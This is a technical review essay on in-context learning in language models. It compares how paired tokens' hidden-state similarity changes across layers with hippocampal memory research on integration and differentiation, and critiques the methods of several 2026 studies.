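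The mixing model is incomplete, as Arditi acknowledges. Real heads transform the information they copy, and the network repeats the process over many layers. The model also doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging over more tokens is unlikely to explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over only the last 50 tokens even in long contexts.

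Mixing also matters for single pairs. In the sequence x y x y, each item repeatedly follows the other, so the simple mixing model turns x into x + y and y into y + x, which are identical. Real attention heads wouldn't make the two vectors identical, but the items could grow more alike just because each state records the token before it. If similarity rose about as much between two words that appear side by side but don't predict each other, that would point to this explanation.

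### Is the map only a by-product?

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether Llama uses the layout. Ransome ran ten walks over the same arrangement of words, found three directions that captured most of the layout, and removed them from Llama's hidden states. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect.

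The layout also seemed to contribute to accuracy beyond its effect through the strongest copying heads. Removing the top 32 heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 19% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the copying heads are mainly responsible for the model's correct answers, partly by using the layout.

The result shows that the model uses something in those directions, but it may not be the map. Those directions best distinguish the 16 words, so deleting them could make the current word harder to identify. It could also damage the record of the preceding word, which the induction heads use. Either effect would reduce accuracy even in a model that only copies. A better control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't reflect the layout.

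Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by putting two layouts in one prompt. They mixed 100-token stretches of walks over a grid and walks over a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the prompt contained equal shares of each, both layouts appeared in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, in perpendicular directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend. One could easily check this by applying Arditi's mixing step to the same walks.

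One of their own measurements also fits poorly with their report that the ring became clearly visible between 200 and 1,400 tokens. The normalised energy rose from 0.785 with short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with a spread of 0.076. Lower energy means a better match, so this measure gives no sign that the layout improved.

They then used activation patching, copying the final hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. Patching late layers almost completely switched the model's preference to the grid's neighbours, including neighbours that never appeared next to that word in the ring prompt. However, a late state may already contain the predicted next word, in which case the patch transfers an answer already computed from the grid prompt.

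In a second intervention, the researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring states over many prompts and added it to new ring prompts, which avoids copying any particular prompt's answer. The intervention moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. It worked less well for links that hadn't appeared in the prompt.

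Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and knowledge of the overall layout work in parallel. The evidence for copying is stronger, because removing the heads that do the copying eliminates most of the accuracy. The evidence that the layout contributes separately is suggestive, and nearly all of it comes from one model and from predictions of the very next word.

### When geometry tracks performance

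In other tasks, the arrangement of hidden states often changes as a model learns from its prompt, but the change doesn't always come with better answers. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the path from one token's hidden state to the next in Gemma 2 27B, and compared each layer with the first. A straighter path might make the next state easier to predict.

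In ordinary text, the path was straightest in layers 15 to 25 and became less straight towards the output. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the effect. In walks over a grid of 36 words, the path in the same middle layers became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Its average straightness at each length correlated with the scores of valid neighbours ($r$ = 0.99), though this comparison covers only five lengths.

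The model did about as well on five-word walks it hadn't seen as on walks it had seen once before. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that it wasn't relying only on copying. But a walk counted as new as long as it repeated no earlier sequence of four or more words. Its individual word pairs could still have appeared earlier, and an induction head needs only those pairs to copy the next word.

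The relationship did not hold when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. In those prompts, the path became straighter only where a fixed template was repeated, and the changes did not correlate with whether the model answered correctly. This exception is important here because a country and its capital are a learned pair.

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) chose a direction in a model's last-layer hidden states and labelled sentences by whether their states fell above or below the average along it. The model was then given up to several hundred labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Across eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights, learning speed was closely related to how much the states varied along the chosen direction, and learning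 was much faster when they varied a lot.

As the models learned, the last-layer states of the two classes became easier to separate with a straight boundary, and each class spread out in fewer directions. Accuracy correlated with the measure of separability at 0.83 and with the number of directions at −0.87. When the states varied little along the chosen direction, the classes remained hard to separate even after hundreds of examples.

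These correlations don't show that the arrangement causes the accuracy. The model computes its answer from the last layer, so separating the classes well there is nearly the same as answering correctly. Comparing accuracy with the arrangement in an earlier layer would be more informative, since a change there could precede the answer.

They also found that the models' answers most resembled those of a simple method that compares each new sentence with the average of each class. Other simple learning methods were more accurate than the models when they used the same last-layer states. Even the last layer therefore contained information about the labels that the models didn't fully use.

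Zeng and Wang (2026) intervened on the representational geometry of Llama and Qwen models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. Occasionally, all the correct answers switched without warning. A model that had learned the answers switch together could correct all four after a single error, whereas one that had learned four separate pairs would have to relearn each.

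In sessions where models made this inference, the hidden states represented the current set of answers in a similar way for different words. The pattern was strongest in the middle-to-higher layers. The researchers left out the last layer to reduce the direct influence of the output. When they trained models to have this pattern in their higher layers, the inference became 2.7 times as common. This is better evidence than a correlation that models use the pattern, although training may have changed other things in the models too.

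Xu and colleagues found similar evidence for in-context learning of word meanings, where restoring structure shared by the middle and late layers recovered most of the model's preference for the right word. As in the immediate version of the walk, the model had to answer straight away, so the result doesn't show that the model could have used the structure later or for another purpose.

The contents of a layer and their effects can also change within a prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that hidden states can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. Pushing the hidden states along the same direction could also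 have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A probe or intervention that works early in a prompt may therefore fail later, so researchers need to test it at the point where they want to know what the model uses.

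## How do two items' representations change at the last layer as they are paired?

Pairing two items could increase the similarity of their hidden states, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Memory researchers ask the same question about patterns of brain activity, and Kolling and colleagues took their hypotheses and much of their experimental design from that research.

### Three predictions from memory research

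Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two neurons when one repeatedly helps the other fire. It therefore predicts integration. If two items keep appearing together, their neurons will fire together, and the connections between those neurons will strengthen until the two items activate similar patterns. Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022), in *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, cite experiments that fit this prediction. After people had repeatedly seen arbitrary pairs of objects together, the two objects in a pair evoked more similar activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

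Theories of pattern separation predict differentiation, because a memory system may need to move overlapping memories apart to avoid confusing them. *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* (Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people learned that two similar scenes, such as two barns, went with the same face. Afterwards, the hippocampal patterns for the two similar scenes were less alike than those for unrelated scenes.

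The non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis is an attempt to explain both results. According to the hypothesis, the outcome depends on how active one memory becomes while a person processes the other. If the other memory stays nearly inactive, nothing changes. If it becomes moderately active, the connections that the two memories share weaken and the memories move apart. If it becomes highly active, those connections strengthen and the memories move together. A graph of the change against this activity starts near zero, dips and then rises, which researchers call a U-shape.

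The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody knows in advance how similar two pictures must be to fall in the dip, and past experience may move the dip. Almost any result from an experiment with only two or three levels of similarity could fit some part of the curve. A better test uses many levels and checks whether differentiation appears and then disappears as similarity increases.

### The dip in the human hippocampus

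Wammes and colleagues used an image-recognition network to create pairs of abstract images at eight levels of similarity. The correlation between the two images in the network's upper layers rose from about 0 at level 1 to about 1 at level 8, while in the lower layers it stayed at about 0.25. The images had no meaning, so people were unlikely to have existing associations between them. When 30 people arranged the images by how alike they looked, the distances between paired images agreed well with the intended similarity levels.

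Another 36 people saw eight of these pairs in a brain scanner, one image at a time. The first and last runs showed the images in random order so the researchers could record a separate activity pattern for each image before and after learning. In the six runs in between, the second image of each pair always came right after the first. Nobody told the participants about the pairs, and their only task was to press a button whenever a grey square appeared.

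For each pair, the researchers measured the correlation between the two activity patterns before and after learning, then subtracted the first value from the second. They expected the clearest dip in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few neurons are active at once. In areas where more neurons are active, even fairly dissimilar images might activate each other's memories too strongly to fall in the dip.

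To test the shape, they fitted a curve with a dip to the data from all participants but one, used it to predict the changes in the remaining person, and repeated this for each participant. In the dentate gyrus, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.134 with the results (p = 0.022). The fit was not significant in CA1 (0.116), CA2/3 (0.082), or the hippocampus as a whole (0.084). The correlation in CA1 is nearly as high as in the dentate gyrus, so the experiment gives little reason to think the effect occurs only in the dentate gyrus.

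In the dentate gyrus, the representations of paired images became reliably less alike at moderate similarity (levels 5 and 6). At high similarity (level 8), their correlation rose by 0.057, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.147. The results support differentiation at moderate similarity that disappears at high similarity, but they don't establish integration. The button task was unrelated to the pairs, so it can't show whether differentiation helped people remember them.

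In *Interactions Between Memories During Learning*, Ali looked for the same curve in people's choices. Participants learned pairs of images, then were shown one image and chose its partner from four subtly wrong versions. Choosing a version too similar to the given image indicated integration, and choosing one too different indicated differentiation. The choices fitted the hypothesis when people picked up the pairs as regularities in a sequence, but less well when they learned them as specific events. Ali suggests that a second process, competitive differentiation, may also be involved, in which two memories move further apart the more strongly they activate each other.

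### A network that produces the dip

Ritvo and colleagues built a small neural network to test whether weakening and strengthening individual connections could move whole memories apart or together. The network has two input layers, a hidden layer and an output layer. It holds two memories, A and B, each with six units in the hidden layer. The researchers set how many of these units the memories share, from none to five.

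When the network receives A, A's six units become active. Late in each trial, the network lowers the inhibition that normally keeps other units inactive, and B's units may become active too. Their activity depends mainly on how much input they get from the units that A and B share. The network then adjusts each connection according to the product of the activities of the two units it joins.

In one simulation, a connection within the hidden layer stayed the same if the product of its two units' activities was below 0.15, weakened if it was between 0.15 and 0.4, and strengthened if it was higher. Suppose a shared unit has an activity of 0.9. If one of B's own units has an activity of 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the connection between them stays the same. If B's unit has an activity of 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the connection weakens. At 0.7, the product is 0.63 and the connection strengthens.

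With no shared units or only one, the memories did not change. With two they moved apart, and with three or more they moved together. Differentiation happened in two steps:

1. When A appeared, B's four other units became moderately active, and the network cut their connections to the two shared units.
2. When B next appeared, only those four units responded at first. The hidden layer normally has six active units, so B picked up two new ones that had not belonged to A.

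Only B changed during differentiation, and it had to change abruptly. If the network only partly weakened the connections, the shared units became active again the next time B appeared, and the two memories could recombine. Differentiation therefore required a high learning rate, while integration also occurred at low rates.

The simulation reproduced an experiment on memory for colours, in which people learned pairs of objects that differed only in colour. When the colours were 48 degrees apart on a colour wheel, people remembered them accurately. At 24 degrees they remembered the colours as more different than they were, but at 6 degrees they did not. The network showed the same pattern, except that it also pulled the colours together when they were most similar, which did not happen in the experiment.

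The model shows that the hypothesis can work, but it is weak evidence that the brain works this way. Ritvo and colleagues built the U-shaped rule into the connections and set the other parameters by hand. Differentiation arose in a much smaller range of settings than integration did. They also cite a brain-imaging study by Molitor and colleagues with nearly the opposite result, in which weaker activity of the competing memory was associated with integration and stronger activity with differentiation.

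### Finding pairs at every level of similarity

Many levels of similarity are much easier to test in a language model, because researchers can compute exactly how similar any two tokens' hidden states are. Kolling and colleagues tested six base models (four Llama, one Gemma and one Mistral), which were trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

Each prompt repeats a pair and stops after the cue, as in x y x y x. If x appears $r$ times, representational change at the last layer is

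$$\Delta S_r = \cos(h_{x_r}, h_{y_r}) - \cos(h_{x_1}, h_{y_1})$$

where $h_{x_1}$ and $h_{y_1}$ are the hidden states the first time the pair appears, and $h_{x_r}$ and $h_{y_r}$ are those at the final repetition. If the similarity was 0.65 at first and 0.50 at the end, the change is −0.15, which counts as differentiation. Kolling and Toneva (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Plasticity in Large Language Models*, a short earlier version of the study, explain that the final y is the token the model predicts, since the prompt stops just before it.

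The first y comes directly after x, so its hidden state may already contain information about x. This means the starting point isn't quite a measurement of two unrelated items. In the brain-imaging experiment, by contrast, people saw the images in random order before learning.

The researchers divided starting similarities from 0.1 to 0.95 into 17 groups, each 0.05 wide. For each model, they found 12 pairs per group, or 204 in total. They excluded numbers, punctuation and very common words such as "the". The models have different vocabularies, so each has its own set of pairs.

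Testing every possible pair would take too long, because even the smallest vocabulary allows about 100 million. Kolling and colleagues instead adapted an algorithm that other researchers had designed for finding prompts that make models misbehave:

1. Choose a random token x and start with the pair (x, x).
2. Measure how far the pair's similarity is from the middle of the target range.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how replacing the second token with any other token in the vocabulary would change this distance, and keep the 256 most promising replacements.
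4. Run the model on each of these and keep the one that comes closest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the similarity falls within the range. After 100 unsuccessful rounds, start again with a new x.

The gradient only gives an approximation, which is why the fourth step checks the actual similarity. The model's weights stay the same throughout. (The formula printed in the paper uses half the width of the range where the text describes its midpoint, probably by mistake.)

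The search starts with the same token twice, so it need not replace either copy if the two already have the right similarity. The paper lists three example pairs for every group and model. In the group with similarities from 0.9 to 0.95, 16 of the 18 examples are the same token twice, such as "pricing" and "pricing". In the group just below, 12 of the 18 are. Llama3.1-8b is the main exception, with only one such example in these two groups. In Mistral-7b, such pairs appear from a similarity of 0.45 upwards.

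The examples cover only a quarter of the pairs, so the proportion in the full set could differ. But a same-token pair hardly tests whether a model can link two items, because the model only has to keep repeating one token. Same-token pairs may also behave differently from other pairs, which matters for the right-hand end of the curve.

### Encoding, consolidation and forgetting

Kolling and colleagues divided learning into three phases according to accuracy. Encoding is the initial rise, which lasts until accuracy reaches 97% of its peak. During consolidation, accuracy stays within 3% of the peak. Forgetting begins when accuracy falls more than 3% below the average of the previous two measurements.

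| Model | End of encoding | Peak accuracy | Start of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 98% ($r$ = 3) | 100% ($r$ = 30) | none |
| Llama3.1-8b | 97% ($r$ = 4) | 100% ($r$ = 100) | none |
| Llama3.2-1b | 96% ($r$ = 5) | 100% ($r$ = 150) | none |
| Llama3.2-3b | 97% ($r$ = 6) | 100% ($r$ = 150) | none |
| Llama2-7b | 87% ($r$ = 8) | 90% ($r$ = 30) | 86% ($r$ = 40) |
| Mistral-7b | 96% ($r$ = 8) | 100% ($r$ = 600) | 83% ($r$ = 3,000) |

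Forgetting is surprising in a task that only gets easier with repetition. Llama2-7b began to forget in a prompt of 79 tokens, although its context window holds about 4,000. Mistral-7b began at about 6,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that its late forgetting is connected with its sliding-window attention, in which each layer has access to only a limited span of earlier tokens. They don't know why Llama2-7b forgets so early.

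To compare the models, the researchers stretched each phase to the same length and averaged the changes within each similarity group. They found a different pattern in each phase:

| Phase | Low starting similarity | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | More alike | More alike up to about 0.6, then little change | Little change |
| Consolidation | More alike, but less so than in encoding | Less alike | Little change |
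| Forgetting | Much more alike | No significant differentiation | Less alike |

The U-shape appeared only during consolidation. In that phase, pairs with a starting similarity between 0.55 and 0.75 became significantly less alike, even after correction for testing 17 groups in three phases. These pairs had become slightly more alike during encoding, so differentiation began only after the models had mostly learned the task.

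The forgetting results come from only two models, while the other two phases include all six. Part of the difference between the consolidation and forgetting curves could therefore be due to which models were included.

The dip appears fairly robust. It was present during consolidation in the separate plots for each model, and Kolling and Toneva found consistent patterns when they repeated the experiment with 100 pairs per group in Llama2-7b and Llama3.2-1b. Where it starts and ends is less certain, since they reported significant differentiation only from 0.6 to 0.75. They described encoding differently, as a general decline in which more similar pairs differentiated more.

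### How well does the curve fit the hypothesis?

Kolling and colleagues conclude that the pattern matches the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis. They describe the hypothesis broadly, allowing pairs at either end of the curve to integrate or stay the same. The version that Wammes and colleagues tested is more specific, and the language models match it only in the middle:

| Starting similarity | Hypothesis | Dentate gyrus | Language models in consolidation |
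|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No change | No reliable change | More alike |
| Moderate | Less alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| High | More alike | No reliable change | Little change |

The dips seem to occur in almost the same place, but this is probably a coincidence. Levels 5 and 6 in the brain-imaging experiment correspond to intended correlations of about 0.57 and 0.71, and the language models' dip runs from 0.55 to 0.75. The brain-imaging scale measures how much two images have in common in an image-recognition network, while the language-model scale is the cosine similarity of last-layer states, which can be high even for unrelated tokens.

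We would also expect part of the language models' curve for a statistical reason. The researchers plot starting similarity on the horizontal axis and also subtract it from final similarity to calculate the change on the vertical axis. Suppose learning gave every pair a final similarity of 0.6. Pairs that began at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 would then change by +0.4, 0 and −0.3, so the graph would slope steadily downwards even though learning had the same result for every pair. Wammes and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their horizontal axis was the images' similarity in a separate network.

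The downward slope on the left of the U is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory. The return towards zero on the right is more informative, but that part of the curve has the most same-token pairs. The researchers also didn't test for the return directly. They tested whether similarity had fallen in each group, and the lack of a significant fall among the most similar pairs doesn't show that the curve turned upwards. Fitting a curve, as Wammes and colleagues did, would be a better test of the shape.

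The mechanism can't be exactly the same either. In the hypothesis, memories move because connections between neurons weaken or strengthen. A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so its hidden states change only because there is more text before them. Ritvo and colleagues' network also predicts that when two items differentiate, only one of them moves, and that it moves abruptly. Comparing each item's final state with its first state would show which one moved, which the similarity between the two items can't show. Following single pairs from one repetition to the next would show whether the change was sudden.

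### Vocabulary interference

In Ritvo and colleagues' network, an item competes only with its partner. In a language model that has to predict y after x, y also competes with every other token in the vocabulary. Kolling and colleagues suspected that this wider competition affects how a pair's representations change, and defined a measure of it called vocabulary interference.

They compute it before learning, from the first presentation of the pair. They keep x fixed, put each of 1,000 randomly chosen tokens after it in turn, and record the last-layer state at that second token. Vocabulary interference is the typical similarity between these states and the state at the real target:

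$$I(x, y) = \operatorname{median}_t \, \cos(h_{y \mid x},\, h_{t \mid x})$$

Here $h_{y \mid x}$ is the state at $y$ when it follows $x$, and $h_{t \mid x}$ is the state at another token $t$ in the same place. If there were only five alternatives, with similarities to the target of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the interference would be 0.6. A target with high interference has a state similar to those of many other tokens that could have followed the same cue.

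The researchers first divided their original pairs into three equal groups with low, medium and high interference. Pairs with low starting similarity became more alike in all three groups, and pairs that started between 0.6 and 0.7 mostly became less alike. Above 0.7, pairs with low interference tended to become more alike and pairs with high interference less alike, so the average change was close to zero. This may be why very similar pairs appeared stable in the original curve.

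Similarity and interference could be related in the original pairs, so the researchers then built a larger set that covered the combinations of the two more evenly. They used the million pairs that the 1,000 sampled tokens can form and aimed for at least ten pairs in each combination of similarity and interference. The effect of interference became clearer:

| Starting similarity | Low interference | Medium or high interference |
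|---|---|---|
| Low | More alike | More alike, but by less |
| Moderate | Less alike | Less alike, with a larger change at higher interference |
| High | Little change | Less alike |

With medium or high interference, the curve no longer returns to zero on the right. The U-shape therefore depends on which targets the experiment uses and isn't a general rule for how a model changes two items' representations when it pairs them.

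Kolling and colleagues attribute the effect to competition. If many other tokens resemble the target, the model has to make the pair more distinctive to avoid confusing the target with them. Pairs that start far apart can move closer with little risk of confusion, but pairs that start close together in a crowded region have little room to do so, and they separate.

This explanation is plausible, but the measure captures competition only indirectly. Tokens compete to follow x through their output vectors, whereas vocabulary interference compares the hidden states after each token has appeared. Two tokens could have similar hidden states just because similar text is likely to follow them. Measuring how close y's output vector is to those of other tokens would test the explanation more directly.

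A shared component in the hidden states could also produce part of the effect. If most last-layer states point partly in the same direction, a target that points strongly in that direction will resemble almost every alternative and have high interference. Any change that moves the target's state away from that direction would then lower its similarity to x, whether or not the model needed to separate the two. Centring or standardising the states before comparing them would help rule this out.

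The study also looked for a link to forgetting. In Llama2-7b, between the end of consolidation ($r$ = 30) and the start of forgetting ($r$ = 40), the pairs' average similarities moved closer to the most common interference values. The researchers suggest that growing competition from other tokens might have impaired the model's memory of the pair, but they call this speculative. The evidence comes from one model at two points in time.

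### Ordinary dictionary words

The search considered only the similarity of hidden states, so it produced many odd pairs, such as "artifactId" and "gew". These pairs are comparable to the meaningless images used in the brain-imaging experiment, but ordinary words might behave differently. Kolling and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with single-token words from WordNet, a large dictionary database. This restriction left about 2,400 of the 28,000 usable tokens in Llama2-7b and 4,800 of 10,000 in Llama3.2-1b. The new pairs included "code" and "rabbit", and "moon" and "window".

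At the last layer, the models went through the same phases of learning, but the U-shape largely disappeared. Representational change declined steadily as the initial similarity between two words increased. The most similar pairs became less similar instead of staying the same.

The researchers attribute this to vocabulary interference. Nearly all the dictionary words had high interference, while the original pairs covered a wide range. Very similar pairs with high interference had also moved apart in the earlier test, so one would expect a steady decline for the dictionary words. The researchers conclude that the U-shape emerges only under particular conditions of interference.

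The two results are consistent, but the dictionary test changed more than interference. None of the listed dictionary pairs repeats a token, so the new set may also have lacked the same-token pairs that were common at the right-hand end of the original curve. Subtracting the starting similarity would also produce a steady decline as a statistical effect. To isolate interference, the researchers could compare dictionary pairs with other pairs that have the same starting similarity and interference, excluding repeated tokens from both sets.

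The decline also resembles competitive differentiation, the rival process Ali describes, in which stronger activation of a competing memory leads to more differentiation. Dictionary words are more typical of the text language models process than pairs like "artifactId" and "gew", so the steady decline may be a better guide than the U-shape to how these models treat ordinary words. But the test covered only two fairly small models, and its authors present it as preliminary.

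### Why measure the last layer?

Kolling and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the last layer. The model computes its next-token scores from this layer, so the layer's hidden states directly affect task performance. They also compare the last layer, which comes at the end of the model's processing, to the hippocampus, which sits at the top of the brain's memory system and receives information that other regions have already processed.

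The analogy between the last layer and the hippocampus is loose. Both come last in a sequence of computations, but the last layer prepares a prediction, whereas researchers study the hippocampus mainly for its role in forming and retrieving memories. In the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, most text models also matched human brain activity best in their middle layers, though the review didn't focus on the hippocampus.

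The first reason is sound for a study of how hidden states affect the answer, but it also makes the changes harder to interpret. In a repeated pair, the model has to predict y from the state at x and x from the state at y, which alone could push the two states apart. The differentiation could then come from these different predictions and tell us little about how the model represents the link between the items. Earlier layers are further from the prediction, and the researchers' preliminary measurements there gave curves with a different shape.

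## What changes when the same pairs are measured in earlier layers?

Part of the change at the last layer may come from prediction rather than from the link between the two items. Measuring the same pairs in earlier layers could show how much.

### How prediction pulls on the last layer

A token's score is the product of the last hidden state $h$ and the token's output vector $u$. In x y x y, the state at x therefore needs a large product with $u_y$, and the state at y needs one with $u_x$. The simplest way to achieve this is for $h_x$ to point towards $u_y$, and for $h_y$ to point towards $u_x$. If both states went all the way, their similarity would be

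$$\cos(h_x, h_y) = \cos(u_y, u_x)$$

whatever it was at the start. Suppose the two output vectors have a cosine of 0.6. A pair that starts at 0.2 then rises by 0.4, and a pair that starts at 0.7 falls by 0.1. If x and y are the same token, both states predict that token and the target similarity is 1, so a same-token pair that starts at 0.95 hardly moves.

Real states needn't go all the way, because much of a hidden state has little effect on the token scores. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of each state's squared length comes to lie along the output vector, while the rest keeps its starting similarity $S_1$. The change is then

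$$\Delta S = \lambda\,\bigl(\cos(u_x, u_y) - S_1\bigr)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the changes in the example are half as large but have the same signs.

For pairs of different tokens, this gives a straight line that slopes down. Same-token pairs can bend the line into a rough U shape. The next table assumes a complete pull, an output-vector cosine of 0.6, and the same share of same-token pairs as in the examples that Kolling and colleagues list.

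| Starting similarity | Same-token pairs | Change for different tokens | Average change in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.15 | 0 of 18 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| 0.40–0.45 | 0 of 18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 0.65–0.70 | 2 of 18 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 12 of 18 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 16 of 18 | −0.33 | +0.03 |

The three groups between 0.70 and 0.85 average between −0.03 and +0.07. So the average falls steeply, dips just below zero and then stays close to it, roughly as the published curve does.

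This is a deduction from how the model computes its output. Nobody has reported it as a finding, and the value of 0.6 is invented. Kolling and colleagues explain their curve by vocabulary interference, and some of their results favour that explanation. Among pairs with the same starting similarity, those with more interference moved further apart, which the formula above does not explain. A simple pull towards one fixed level should also move a pair in only one direction, but pairs with low starting similarity rose sharply during encoding and then fell gradually during consolidation.

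Mistral-7b's listed examples allow an easy check because they include same-token pairs with starting similarities as low as 0.45 to 0.5, such as "One" and "One". If same-token pairs are strongly pulled together, these pairs should become much more alike, while different-token pairs with the same starting similarity should change far less.

The way the researchers chose their pairs adds another downward slope. How similar two states are depends partly on the tokens and partly on the setting. The first x comes right after the marker that opens the text, and the first y comes after a single x. Choosing pairs with a similarity of 0.9 in that setting favours pairs that the setting happens to make more alike. Later in the prompt, their similarity will tend to be closer to the average even if the model has learned nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. If the average is 0.4 and the similarities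 in the two settings have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, pairs chosen at 0.9 will later average 0.65, and pairs chosen at 0.1 will average 0.25.

Both processes produce a falling line, so a researcher can't tell from the line which of them is at work, but could find out with a sequence of three tokens. In x y z x y z, the state at x predicts y and the state at y predicts z, so prediction pulls the similarity of x and y towards the similarity of the output vectors of y and z. The researcher could keep x and y fixed and compare a z whose output vector is close to y's with one whose output vector is far from it. Because z comes after the first x and y, the starting similarity would be the same in both versions, and so would any regression to the mean. A difference between the versions would then be evidence of the pull from prediction.

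### Where do states turn towards the prediction?

An earlier layer helps only if its states don't yet consist mostly of the prediction. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for where this changes by applying vocabulary projection at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. A state usually decoded to the token the model had just read in the early layers and to the next token in the late layers. In a sentence about the Fourier transform, for example, the state at "musical" decoded to "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21, though the text continued with "chord".

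On average, the switch came around layer 17 of 26, though the depth varied between tokens. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar switch at other depths. The plain projection is unreliable in middle layers, so some of the prediction may be present earlier than the projection shows. Layer 17 is about 65% of the way through the model, which is still a middle layer as defined here. A layer near half depth is therefore safer for measuring a pair than one at two thirds.

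Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, provides evidence that useful information disappears during this switch. Kim trained a small transformer with 12 layers and 92 million weights, not counting its token vectors, and used linear probes to read the previous token and the next token from each layer. At layer 10, the previous-token probe had an average loss of 2.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the right token. By layer 12, that probability had dropped to about 2%. A baseline given only the current token would assign about 0.5%.

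To find y again when a pair repeats, an induction circuit needs a record that x came just before y. The last two layers of Kim's model therefore lose much of this record, which is the stored half of the link between x and y, while they complete the prediction.

Kim also trained models in which one stack of layers stores context and a separate stack predicts the next token. The storage stack kept the previous-token record up to its top layer, with a typical probability of about 13% in one version, and never predicted the next token well. Switching off the three storage heads that attended most to the previous token raised the loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier text by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with at most 0.020 for control heads. This shows that a model can keep the record and the prediction separate, and that its predictions depend on the record. Ordinary models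 hold both in one vector, so a middle layer can at best separate them partly. The shift from record to prediction may also happen at a different depth in much larger models.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found similar evidence by tracking small transformers as they trained on invented languages. One language had eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE for inputs like "dark red, small circle". Early in training, the last-layer states of inputs that shared a colour or a shape were more alike than those of inputs that shared neither. With enough training and a large enough model, this structure faded, and states with different labels became closer to equally far apart, as an existing theory predicts.

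Similarity at the last layer came to depend only on what the model had to output. Shared colours and shapes could remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers, but Zhao and colleagues leave a detailed study of those layers for later. Training changed their models' weights over thousands of passes through the data, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a pair learned from a prompt.

### The first measurements in earlier layers

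Kolling and colleagues report preliminary measurements from six layers of three models, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma2-9b. They used layers 1 and 2, two layers from the middle of the network, and the two just before the last. They measured two sets of pairs:

- **Pairs chosen at the earlier layer.** The researchers ran a new search for each layer, so that the pairs covered the range of starting similarities at that layer, and then measured the change there.
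- **Pairs chosen at the last layer.** They took the pairs from the main experiment and measured how the states of those same pairs changed in earlier layers.

Searching in earlier layers needed a different algorithm, because replacing a token with the candidate ranked highest by the gradient often failed to bring the pair closer to the target similarity. The researchers suspected that the steps were too large, so they limited the search to candidates with smaller gradients and tightened the limit whenever a step didn't help enough. Models did about as well on the task with the new pairs as with the old ones.

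The two sets of pairs gave different curves:

| Layers | Pairs chosen at the earlier layer | Pairs chosen at the last layer (consolidation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Erratic, no consistent trend | More alike; curve flat or falling slightly |
| Middle | Steady decline, with the strongest differentiation above 0.7 | More alike; curve flat or falling slightly, then more clearly in later layers |
| Just before the last | Steady decline, weaker than in the middle | A U begins to form, but its lowest point is not significant |

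The researchers conclude that representations first integrate, then gradually develop a U-shape as they pass through the model's layers. They also find that vocabulary interference increases with depth, and suggest that growing competition between possible next tokens causes the stronger differentiation in later layers.

That explanation fits only the pairs chosen at the last layer. The other pairs differentiated more in the middle layers than in the late ones, although interference was lower in the middle. Interference may also rise with depth simply because the states in later layers share a larger common component. It is a median cosine similarity, so a larger common component would increase it even if the competition between tokens stayed the same.

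### Can both curves be right?

In the middle layers, the items in one set of pairs moved apart if they started out similar, while those in the other set moved together almost regardless of how similar they were at first. The difference may come mostly from how the researchers sorted the pairs.

For pairs both chosen and measured at layer 16, two things had their full effect in making the curve slope down: regression to the mean, and subtracting the starting similarity to calculate the change. Pairs chosen at the last layer seem to have stayed in their last-layer groups when measured at layer 16. A pair in the 0.9 group could then have had almost any starting similarity at layer 16, so the curve would be fairly flat.

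If this is right, the steady decline is weak evidence of differentiation in middle layers. The increase in similarity among the pairs chosen at the last layer is somewhat better evidence of integration, because those pairs are typical of the layer being measured, and regression to the mean has little effect on the average of typical pairs. But we can't tell whether learning caused the increase without comparing them to pairs the model didn't learn, since any two tokens might grow more alike as a prompt gets longer.

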